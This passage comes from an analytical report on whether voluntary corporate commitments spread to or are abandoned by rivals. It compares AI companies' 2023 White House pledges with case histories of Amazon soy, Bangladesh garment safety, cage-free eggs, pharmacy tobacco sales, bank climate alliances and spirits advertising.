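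Laws and subsidies cause a similar problem. A company that promises to halve its emissions may keep that promise because a carbon tax has made coal too expensive. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* examines the targets of large and mid-sized American companies from 2000 to 2024 and stresses that voluntary cuts are difficult to separate from those that policy would have caused anyway. The same difficulty will arise with AI companies' promises as more of what they promise becomes law.

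Investors may be able to tell which corporate promises are serious. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, used generative AI to find 2,417 announcements of emissions targets. Share prices tended to fall after the announcements, and they fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most. One would expect this if investors dislike the expense of a promise and can judge whether the company will keep it. A rival might learn more about a leader's sincerity from how the leader's investors react than from the leader's press release, although Anthropic's rivals would have to allow for everything else that affects the value of an AI company.

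Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why companies set targets that their investors dislike. The benefits come later, when climate regulation arrives, and some executives' pay depends partly on environmental goals. Either could lead several companies to set targets without any of them following a peer.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to help address major social problems.

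*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

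OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but many passed only because they made no models that produce sound or pictures. They scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 20.8%.) Rewards for reporting flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34%.

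Companies kept the parts of their pledges that served their own interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. None got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

The scores measure public disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security gets a zero, and good security is often secret. Scores can also be too high. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The companies judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting flaws towards the commitments without specifying that they covered its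 AI systems, so Wang and colleagues did not give it the point.

The study has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign and no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have scored 83% even if it hadn't signed. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index doesn't show this either, because it grades safety practice more broadly and only four of its nine companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

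### Do late followers promise as much and do less?

The White House scores fit the pattern found among the electric utilities, at least at first sight.

| Signed | Companies | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 6 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 0 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 0 | 13.3% |

On paper, the smaller companies that signed in September took on a broader obligation than the July text would have given them. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed it and never had to act. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best.

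Extra time explains little of the gap between the July and September groups, because both had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Apple had only five months. The easy points for labelling don't explain the gap either, since leaving out those four indicators widens it from about 24 percentage points to 28.

The companies' size and line of business are a better explanation. The table's second-to-last column shows how closely signing dates coincide with membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI. Its six members took the top six places. Some later signers hardly develop models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights has little relevance to them. The forum also publishes technical advice that may help its members meet such commitments.

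Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. This is weak evidence against the idea that early signers had more conviction, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and the low score may reflect only that loss.

The forum's members can also be compared with one another, because all six signed the White House commitments in July 2023 but joined the forum at different times. The four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 67%. The early joiners again scored higher, and these companies are all large and all develop models. With only two late joiners, though, one company's habits could account for half the result. Meta, for instance, was giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less reason than the others to describe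 how it protected them.

The utilities provide the best evidence that late followers do less, because they were all in the same business and the researchers measured emissions instead of announcements. The early adopters of climate targets add little to this evidence, because only a few of them improved. But a weak response doesn't show why the late joiners signed, as was also true of the cities that adopted civil service reform late. A company that develops frontier models and signs only for appearances endangers a commitment to develop them safely, while a company that scores badly because it doesn't develop models does not. An outside evaluator could distinguish between the two more quickly than someone counting published documents could.

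## Case histories from other industries: soy, garments, eggs and tobacco

If someone recorded who signed and when, case histories can sometimes show why a particular rival agreed or refused, which averages over hundreds of firms rarely do. Three commitments spread through much of their industries: soy traders stopped buying from newly cleared rainforest, clothing brands agreed to factory inspections in Bangladesh, and American food companies promised to give up eggs from caged hens. The pharmacy chain CVS also made an expensive commitment when it stopped selling tobacco, but its main rivals kept selling it.

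### Soy from cleared rainforest

In April 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, which traced soy from newly cleared rainforest to chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. McDonald's took Greenpeace's side and, with other food companies in Europe, pressed the traders who supplied the soy. That July the traders' two associations promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared from then on, a pact that became known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium. They later moved the cut-off date to July 2008.

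The company that led was a customer of the traders, who then made a joint pledge, so no trader had to go first. The associations' members bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a trader that joined had little business to lose to traders outside the pledge, and a farmer whom one trader turned away had few other buyers.

Checking was easy because soy fields are large and fixed in place. Brazil's space agency was already tracking deforestation by satellite, so nobody needed a farmer's permission to inspect the land. A working group of traders and campaigners compared the images with maps of soy fields, and the traders stopped buying from farms that had broken the rule.

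Gibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found that almost 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon in the two years before the pact came from clearing forest, but only about 1% did by 2014. That comparison could overstate what the traders' pact achieved, because a farmer can plant soy on old pasture and push a rancher into the forest, and the government was tightening its own controls on clearing during the same years.

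Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation*, handled both problems better. They measured all clearing, whatever grew on the land afterwards, and compared land suitable for soy with other land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after the moratorium. They estimated the moratorium saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, give or take 9,000. They thought it probably couldn't have worked without the government's satellites and land registry.

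Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* that a July 2026 study in *Science* found the pact reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity. In its petition *Tell Chase, Bank of America, and Citi*, the campaign group Rainforest Action Network credits the pact with cutting soy-driven deforestation by 69% in the areas it monitored, but doesn't explain what would have happened there without the pact.

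Soy farmers had long objected that the pact was stricter than the law. Brazil allows landowners in the Amazon to clear 20% of their property, while the traders refused soy from any newly cleared land. The state of Mato Grosso sided with the farmers and passed a law, in force from 1 January 2026, that removed tax incentives from companies in the pact. Four days later the traders' association ABIOVE announced its withdrawal, and companies including Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi were giving up the promise, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). The traders also faced an anti-cartel investigation, according to *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026).

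A shared cause explains these withdrawals better than a reverse cascade does. The same tax law hit all the traders, and they left together through their association. Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026) dates the decision to 25 December, a week before the law took effect. The law also changed the competition between the traders. A trader that broke the promise had previously risked losing customers, but under the new law one that kept it would have lost tax benefits that its departing rivals kept.

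In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court found the pact constitutional but upheld the state laws that had led to its collapse. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling, though Sá Pessoa noticed that it referred to the pact in the past tense. The Mato Grosso soy producers promised to fight any successor. The *Science* study projects that the pact's end could lead to up to 14,000 square kilometres of extra clearing over the next decade. That is more than three-quarters of the area that Heilmayr and colleagues estimate the pact saved in its first decade.

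### Garment factories in Bangladesh

At a meeting in Dhaka in April 2011, unions proposed that Western clothing brands pay to make their suppliers' factories safe. A Bangladeshi union leader recalled in CorpWatch's *Rival Safety Agreements for Bangladesh Garment Factories Announced* that the big brands walked away. The minutes of the meeting record Walmart's view that such investments were not "financially feasible".

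PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, was the first to sign, in March 2012. PVH (2012) promised up to $1 million for a programme of independent inspections that would start once at least three other well-known brands or retailers had joined. If nobody joined, PVH would still make "good faith efforts" alone. The German retailer Tchibo became the second signatory that September. By then more than 600 garment workers had died since 2006, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Tchibo second retailer worldwide to commit to groundbreaking fire safety programme* (2012). More workers died in fires late that year, but no third company signed.

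On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. About a week later, at a meeting sponsored by the German government, the union federation IndustriALL gave retailers until 15 May to sign a safety agreement. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed two days before the deadline. The Irish Times' *H&M, Primark, agree Bangladesh safety plan* reported that Inditex, the owner of Zara, followed within minutes and that Primark also committed. That brought the total to five, enough to start the programme. Clean Clothes Campaign's *We made it!* (2013) names the 31 companies that had signed by midnight on 15 May. There were 75 signatories by July 2013 and 220 two years later.

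H&M doesn't deserve credit for the whole rush, although one union leader did say that it "showed the way". Inditex can't have read and approved a binding contract in a few minutes, so it must have been close to a decision already. It may also have known what H&M was about to do, because the unions were negotiating with several companies at once.

The timing allows a rough comparison of what led companies to sign. In the fourteen months after PVH signed, one other company followed. No new company signed for almost three weeks after the collapse. Then the largest buyer signed just before a deadline, and about thirty companies joined in two days. H&M had said that the plan needed "a broad coalition of brands" to work, which is consistent with a high threshold for joining. The deadline meant that every hesitant brand knew when the others would decide. Brands also had a reason to meet it, because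 IndustriALL warned that companies joining afterwards would have no influence over decisions already made. Inditex and PVH both took seats on the steering committee.

The agreement itself, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is seven pages long and much stricter than a typical corporate pledge:

- An inspector independent of the companies, unions and factories examines the buildings, and publishes each report within six weeks.
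- Brands must make their suppliers carry out the repairs and must ensure that the factories can afford them. If a supplier refuses, the brand must eventually stop buying from it.
- Brands must keep their orders at roughly the previous level for the first two years, as long as this is commercially viable, so they can't avoid the expense simply by moving to another country.
- A committee with equal numbers of company and union members, and a neutral chair, settles disputes. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, and national courts can enforce the result.

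Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* pointed out that the arbitration clause named no seat, rules or governing law, so it was unclear which court could help if a company refused to take part. The unions still used the clause to bring cases against two fashion brands in 2016. The tribunal accepted the claims in September 2017, and both brands settled within five months. The second settlement secured repairs at more than 150 factories, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. Neither case reached a final award, so the clause's weak points remain untested.

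Walmart and Gap wouldn't sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal obligations, which Walmart said would create "unlimited liabilities". The worry had some basis, because the Accord caps each company's contribution to running costs at $500,000 a year but puts no cap on repair costs. Other North American companies, including PVH, Abercrombie & Fitch and the Canadian grocer Loblaw, faced the same risk and signed.

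In July 2013 Walmart, Gap and 15 other North American retailers launched their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it provided for inspections and training, and it offered factories loans for repairs. Sustainable Brands' *Walmart-Backed Alliance Vows to Fix Bangladesh, But Critics Fear Lack of Liability* concluded that accountability was the only major difference between the two. A campaigner for the Accord complained that the American companies were "freeloading" because they would benefit from repairs that the Accord had forced through at the many factories supplying brands in both groups.

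The Alliance is still evidence that the Accord had some influence. Two years earlier Walmart had said that paying for safer factories wasn't feasible, and now it was helping to pay for them. Public anger over Rana Plaza could explain that change by itself, but it can't easily explain why the two schemes resembled each other. The resemblance suggests that the Alliance expected people to judge it by the standard the Accord had set.

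The Alliance closed in 2018 after five years. The Accord's members renewed their agreement, though some companies left at each renewal. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists over 190 companies in 2018 and over 175 in the first year of the 2021 agreement. Membership has since recovered, and in September 2026 the International Accord announced its 300th signatory, a record. The programme then covered more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers. Part of the growth comes from Pakistan, where brands and unions renewed a similar agreement from January 2026. By the organization's own assessment, the original Accord had contributed to safer workplaces for over two million people by 2018. Factories that attract careful brands might have improved anyway, but outsiders can check what the organization found in each building because it publishes its inspection reports.

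### Eggs from hens outside cages

American animal welfare groups had been asking food companies for years to buy only cage-free eggs, which come from hens that can walk around a barn but may never go outdoors. In September 2015, McDonald's agreed to make the change at its restaurants in the US and Canada within ten years. Burger King had made a similar promise in 2012, but McDonald's used about two billion eggs a year in the US alone.

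Many other companies then made similar promises. Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* gives a count from the agricultural lender CoBank of 229 major food companies that promised to use cage-free eggs by 2025. Most of them didn't compete with McDonald's for breakfast customers, but the same campaigners were approaching them one after another and could cite each new promise to the next company. McDonald's probably made the campaigners' job much easier, since a supermarket could hardly claim that the change was impractical after a company that size had agreed to it. But there is little reason to think that a cereal maker or a hotel chain would have copied McDonald's on eggs without the campaigners.

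No contract enforces these pledges, and customers can't tell from the food how the hens were kept, so campaigners do the checking. Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack lists each company's promise and the share of its eggs that it reports as cage-free. Such lists show when a company stops reporting, but they mostly rely on the company's own figures.

National totals are easier to check. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated the cage-free flock at 148.8 million hens in its report of 1 July. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) put the number of hens laying eggs for eating at 312 million on the same date, so about 48% were cage-free, up from less than 10% when McDonald's made its promise.

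That is a big change for an industry that has to rebuild its barns to comply, but the pledges didn't cause all of it. In 2022 California and Massachusetts, home to about one American in seven, began requiring that eggs sold there come from cage-free hens, and several other states passed similar laws. A farmer who builds a new barn may be responding to a pledge from a buyer like McDonald's, to a state law, or to both.

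The 2025 deadline has passed, and the companies' results vary widely. McDonald's reached its American goal early, by 2024. The supermarket chain Kroger replaced its original target with one of about 70% cage-free eggs by 2030. A restaurant chain chooses which eggs it serves, but a supermarket that offers both kinds depends on what shoppers buy, and many buy the cheaper ones. Trevor Amen, an economist at CoBank, saw the problem early. Egg prices had risen during a bird flu outbreak in 2015, then fell sharply just as companies were making their pledges, so the new cage-free eggs had to compete with a glut of cheap ones.

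Even so, the cage-free flock has kept growing. Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026) reported that there were 16% more cage-free hens in March than a year earlier, although retail egg prices had fallen from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen. Some of that increase is recovery from bird flu. Still, companies that miss a deadline don't necessarily abandon the promise, and a count of companies that met the 2025 target would make the pledges look less effective than the number of cage-free hens does.

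### Cigarettes at the pharmacy

In February 2014, without a scandal or disaster forcing it to act, CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco, and in September it removed cigarettes from more than 7,800 stores. According to Wahba (2019), in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?*, CVS was renaming itself CVS Health and wanted to look like a health company, and the decision cost it $2 billion a year in sales.

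*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of the effects, and all six researchers worked for CVS at the time. They followed households that scanned everything they bought. Of the 185 that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31% went at least six months without buying any, compared with 19% of those that had always bought elsewhere. The CVS-only households had been buying less than half as many packs, so some of them would have found it easier to stop. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers found them 38% more likely to stop. Households that had bought both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had always bought elsewhere, presumably because they already knew another shop that sold cigarettes.

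Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a fall of 1%. These two numbers are inconsistent. If 95 million packs were 1% of sales, the 13 states would have bought 9.5 billion packs in eight months, about as many as the whole country was buying, judging by the national sales figures that Wahba quotes. Either the percentage should be higher or the number of packs should be lower.

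A later study, *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), used a government telephone survey instead of shopping data. In counties with many CVS stores, attempts to quit smoking rose by 2.21% over two years compared with counties that had none. There was no significant effect in rural areas, and no change in how many smokers smoked every day. CVS's decision seems to have helped a few people directly, even though most smokers could buy cigarettes elsewhere.

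CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes had much less effect on the other pharmacies. Walgreens and Rite Aid, the two chains most like CVS, kept selling them. *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026) found that Raley's was the only sizeable chain in California to follow voluntarily. In January 2026, 358 of the 489 Walgreens pharmacies in the state were licensed to sell tobacco. Rite Aid never stopped, and by October 2025 it had gone bankrupt and closed all its stores.

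Wahba argues that Walgreens and Rite Aid kept selling cigarettes because they needed the visitors. Cigarettes were a modest and shrinking business, worth about $1.6 billion a year to American drugstore chains, but people who came in for them also bought other things. Both chains' sales outside the pharmacy counter had already fallen for four quarters in a row. CVS's decision may have made tobacco more valuable to its rivals, because some of its smokers had to shop somewhere else. In the terms of the earlier models, CVS's restraint was a strategic substitute for theirs. CVS's own sales were growing slightly by 2019, so giving up tobacco evidently didn't ruin it, but that didn't persuade Walgreens and Rite Aid to give it up too.

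CVS also tried to pressure rival pharmacies. It owned Caremark, one of the largest companies that manage prescription benefits for insurers. *CVS reportedly wants to punish other pharmacies that still sell tobacco* (Kastrenakes, 2014) described a plan to use Caremark against pharmacies that still sold cigarettes, which would also earn back some of CVS's lost revenue. This is close to Salop and Scheffman's idea of profiting by raising rivals' costs. Whatever came of the plan, it didn't persuade Walgreens or Rite Aid to stop selling cigarettes.

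Governments have done more to stop pharmacies selling tobacco. San Francisco banned the practice in 2008, six years before CVS acted, and more than 250 American municipalities have since adopted similar policies, along with Massachusetts, New York and Maine. Walgreens and Rite Aid raised their minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2019, but only after the federal drug regulator had criticized both for selling to minors. Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes the same year, then reversed that decision under new owners. *Walgreens Resumes Selling Vapes* (2026), from TCPRC, a tobacco policy centre at the University of California, Davis, reported in February that about 6,000 of the chain's nearly 8,000 stores would sell them again.

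### Why three spread and one didn't

Four features often appear in explanations of why such commitments spread and last: a few large buyers, cheap monitoring, legal force and a campaigner who keeps watching.

| | Soy | Garments | Eggs | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies that had to act** | A few traders with about 90% of the market | Hundreds of brands, one of them the largest buyer | Hundreds of food companies | Three big drugstore chains and many smaller sellers |
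| **Ease of checking** | Easy, by satellite | Hard, factory by factory | Easy for the nation, hard for one company | Very easy, by looking behind the counter |
| **Legal force** | None | Binding arbitration | None in the pledges, but state laws later | None in the promise, but local and state bans |
| **Who pressed the rivals** | Greenpeace and European customers | Unions and campaigners after a disaster | Animal welfare groups | Health groups |
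| **Position in 2026** | Major traders have left | 300 companies, a record | About 48% of hens cage-free | CVS still abstains, Walgreens still sells |

In the tobacco case, a few large chains dominated the business, anyone could check whether they had stopped selling tobacco, and health organizations kept asking them to stop. Those three features were not enough to make rivals follow. Having only a few companies was not necessary either, because the Accord spread among hundreds of brands.

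The more important difference is how much a company lost by refusing. A soy trader could lose its European customers, and after Rana Plaza a clothing brand could be named in a petition with 900,000 signatures. Walgreens lost very little, since most people don't choose a pharmacy by whether it sells cigarettes. When San Francisco introduced its ban, 76% of consumers told researchers it made no difference to where they shopped. In terms of the example of companies A and B, the penalty *p* was high enough to make refusing a bad choice for the soy traders and many of the clothing brands, but too low to do so for the pharmacies.

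Ease of checking seems to matter more for whether companies keep a promise than for whether they make one. AI companies' promises are harder to check than soy traders', because a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what model is training inside. Embedded evaluators resemble the Accord's inspectors, who had to enter each building. It would help to follow the Accord's precedent of having an inspector whom the companies can't overrule and a fixed number of days before the findings become public.

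Walmart and Gap stayed out of the garment agreement because it was legally binding, and much of the American market stayed out with them. But its legal force also let unions take a brand to arbitration when it fell behind, and the programme is now larger than ever. The soy traders' promise had no legal force but still lasted almost twenty years, which is long for a voluntary pledge. It ended because of a law that penalized companies for going further than the state required. Anyone designing a commitment for AI companies should therefore ask whether some government might object to it, as well as whether a court could enforce it.

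Rivals that refused a demanding commitment sometimes offered a weaker one. Walmart and Gap set up the Alliance, and Kroger aimed for 70% cage-free eggs instead of 100%. A weaker commitment can do good, but it can also make it harder for the public to see who has followed the leader. A shopper who hears that two groups of brands both inspect factories has to read the contracts to learn that only one group's commitment is enforceable. If an AI company hosts embedded evaluators, its rivals could also offer something weaker, for example by inviting outsiders for a short visit and describing it in similar language.

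### The first movers nobody remembers

The soy, garment and egg commitments are famous because many companies joined them. Suppose that 100 companies in different industries each make an expensive public commitment, and that rivals follow in 10 cases. If researchers and journalists write about all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader may conclude that rivals follow about half the time, when they actually follow one time in ten.

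CVS's 2014 decision to stop selling cigarettes is remembered, even though its main rivals didn't follow, because CVS was a huge company and ran an advertising campaign. Target stopped selling cigarettes in 1996, but few people outside tobacco control remember it. Most of California's independent pharmacies had also stopped by the early 2000s, with no visible effect on Walgreens.

The same bias affects explanations of why a commitment spread. A researcher who studies only successes will find campaigners in nearly all of them and may conclude that they were the cause, without learning how many campaigns failed. The Accord's own history includes some of these failures. Brands rejected the unions' plan in April 2011. PVH was the first to sign a later version, but almost no one followed, and on the morning before Rana Plaza fell in April 2013, it still had only two members and no inspectors.

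## Case histories of withdrawal: bank climate pledges and spirits advertising

The Brazilian soy traders left their pact together through their association, so none had to be the first to quit. Companies that leave one at a time may set off a reverse cascade. Two American cases look like examples. In the winter of 2024–25, the six largest US banks quit a climate alliance within weeks of one another. In 1996, the drinks company Seagram broke a ban on broadcast advertising that American distillers had kept for decades.

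### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative founded the alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks from 23 countries, according to Aviation News Online. Each member promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with 1.5°C of global warming. Within 18 months of joining, each bank also had to set targets for 2030 or sooner and name the sectors they covered, such as oil and gas or steel. Membership peaked at nearly 150 banks, as AFP reported in *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), with more than 40% of the world's banking assets.

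Members reported their own progress. The alliance could expel a bank that didn't report, but Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, couldn't tell whether a bank that missed its targets would face any penalty. They also found that banks' ESG ratings, which investors use to compare companies' environmental and social conduct, improved substantially after the banks joined. Investors seem to have expected the first promises to cost the banks money. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by 2% on average when they joined, while later signings had no significant effect on share prices.

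The largest members influenced the rules long before they left. In 2022 several US banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, threatened to quit over stricter enforcement of their targets. The alliance then clarified that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*.

### Six banks in 32 days

Republican politicians had attacked the alliance for years, partly by alleging that it broke antitrust law. Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed before the end of the month, and Morgan Stanley soon afterwards. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, left on 7 January, according to a Reuters story that AllSides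 (2025) reprinted.

Canada's six largest banks followed before the end of January. Japan's three largest had also left by mid-April, according to *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025) by Market Forces, a campaign group. That month the remaining members voted to replace the 1.5°C requirement with "well below 2°C". More than 80% of them took part, and 90% of those were in favour, according to The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally*. Three big European banks, HSBC, Barclays and UBS, still left in July and early August. On 27 August the alliance's leaders proposed ending membership and only publishing guidance, and on 3 October the alliance closed, as ESG Dive (2025) reported.

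The alliance lost 18 members, only about one in eight, between October 2024 and July 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures* (2025). But the six US banks alone made up about 8% of the global banking market, by the business news site Trellis's estimate. Without them, the alliance was much less useful for its purpose of redirecting the world's lending.

### What happened to the targets and the loans

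Most banks that left the alliance did not immediately drop its aims. In 2025 Trellis found that all the departed banks except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their own net-zero pledges. *State of the Banking Transition 2025* (Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what 36 large banks had published by mid-July 2025 and found that 28 still had a 2030 target for at least one sector. Of the scores that could be compared with the previous year's, 95% had not changed.

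Banks retreated from their targets later. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), the next edition, found that banks had reduced their ambition overall and that some had cancelled commitments. None of the banks set a new 2030 target in 2026, partly because 2030 was close and most already had one. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by campaign groups, adds that the Canadian banks RBC and Scotiabank dropped their 2030 targets, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their bans on financing certain coal businesses with case-by-case reviews. At least 12 of the 65 banks it covers revised their oil and gas policies in the year after June 2025, and 8 of those weakened them.

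The same report estimates how much each bank lent to fossil fuel companies or helped them raise by selling shares and bonds. Adding up its figures for three groups of departing banks gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

| Banks | Left the alliance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest US banks | December 2024 to January 2025 | 175.9 | 229.5 | 251.6 |
| Five large Canadian banks | January 2025 | 110.2 | 132.1 | 127.4 |
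| Three largest Japanese banks | By mid-April 2025 | 102.0 | 106.4 | 124.5 |

The US banks' fossil fuel financing rose by 30% in 2024, when all six were members for at least eleven months, and by 10% in the year after they left, so the big American increase began before the exits. The Canadian banks' financing fell by 4% after they left, and the Japanese banks' rose by 17%. These totals depend heavily on how much money oil and gas companies want to raise in a given year, so they can't measure what the alliance achieved.

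### Why the banks left

One explanation is that the promise was easy to give up because it had never bound anyone. There is good evidence that it hadn't. Sastry and colleagues compared European members with other European banks and found that members did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any faster. Their estimates rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Lending to those sectors had fallen by about 20% since 2018, but it fell equally at members and non-members, according to The Japan Times (2024). In *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*, Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024) also found no robust difference, in large loans that several banks make jointly, between banks that had made climate commitments and those that hadn't.

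However, a promise that had always been empty would not explain why banks left when they did, or why they bothered to leave at all. A campaigner quoted in Reccessary's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* suggested that members became reluctant because detailed plans were falling due and the promise was about to become demanding.

Political pressure explains the timing better. In the example of companies A and B, the penalty *p* fell on a company that refused to join, whereas after the election American banks faced a penalty for staying in. All six left between the election and Trump's inauguration on 20 January. The pressure affected them all at once, so they might have left even if none had been watching the others.

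The dates are some evidence that Goldman's exit set the others off. All six banks left within 32 days of one another. If each had picked a day at random from the 76 between the election and the inauguration, their exits would have been that close together only about 5% of the time. But the banks may all have wanted to leave around the end of the year, when boards review their commitments and fewer people read the news, and that would bunch the exits just as tightly. The order doesn't help either, because one of the six had to be first whatever the cause.

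The foreign exits are harder to attribute to a shared cause. European regulators were asking banks for more climate planning in 2025, yet HSBC and Barclays left seven months after the Americans. Both do a lot of business in the United States, so American politics could have affected them directly, but they had been exposed to that pressure since November, months before they left.

Hartanto and colleagues tracked the share prices of 102 listed banks through the departures. On average, a bank's share price did not change significantly when it left the alliance, but on several exit dates the shares of banks that stayed fell. Investors apparently thought that each departure made membership more of a burden for the remaining banks, as one would expect in a reverse cascade. However, the falls occurred on only some of the exit dates, and bad political news on those days could also have caused them.

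Some researchers attribute the banks' withdrawal more to business than to politics. According to Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, European banks that sharply cut fossil fuel lending lost the business to other banks and private lenders, and major banks then increased their lending to win it back. This is the leakage that Copeland and Taylor described for pollution. The explanation fits the 30% jump in 2024, but a bank that had already increased its lending had no commercial need to resign as well.

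The most likely explanation is that the promise had required little of the banks, the election made membership a liability, and Goldman's exit determined which month the others left. The claim about Goldman's effect on the timing is the least certain.

### Whisky on television

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Nobody documented why. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade body, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), said the practice began as an olive branch after Prohibition, when distillers had only just got their licences back.

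Brewers and winemakers never joined the distillers' advertising ban, which hurt distillers more as television grew. In 1995 the beer industry spent $626 million on television advertising, while the spirits industry spent $227.6 million on advertising of every kind, according to figures that DISCUS gave the Los Angeles Times (1997). Spirits sales had been falling for 15 years.

Seagram tested the ban in small steps. In March 1996 it ran a commercial for Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched cable broadcast of a horse-riding event. In June it ran the same commercial on a local NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. About 100 people called the company with mixed opinions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Seagram then advertised on other small stations and, in October, on radio.

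Politicians objected more loudly than viewers did. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, called the commercials "a troubling new development", and a congressman wanted to outlaw them. DISCUS nevertheless dropped its own ban for the whole industry on 7 November, according to the Minnesota Daily, eight months after the first commercial.

The other distillers were then free to advertise, but in April 1998 Seagram was still among the few on English-language television, because ABC, CBS, NBC, Fox and most of their local stations refused the commercials, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. NBC was the first to give in. In December 2001 it made a deal with Diageo, the maker of Smirnoff vodka, to run messages against alcohol abuse and later ordinary advertising. Committees in both houses of Congress asked NBC to reconsider or risk having to explain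 itself at hearings, and it backed out in March 2002. By then spirits commercials had run on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*.

Political pressure can't explain this withdrawal, because it pushed the other way. President Clinton used a radio address to ask broadcasters to keep the commercials off the air. Falling sales and competition from beer affected every distiller and probably explain why the industry wanted to withdraw, but sales had been declining for 15 years, so they don't explain why it did so in 1996. Seagram's experiment helps explain the timing, because it showed the other distillers how little the public minded. But DISCUS announced one decision for all its members, so the record doesn't show whether Seagram changed their minds or they had wanted to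 advertise for years. DISCUS may also have dropped the rule because it could no longer enforce it.

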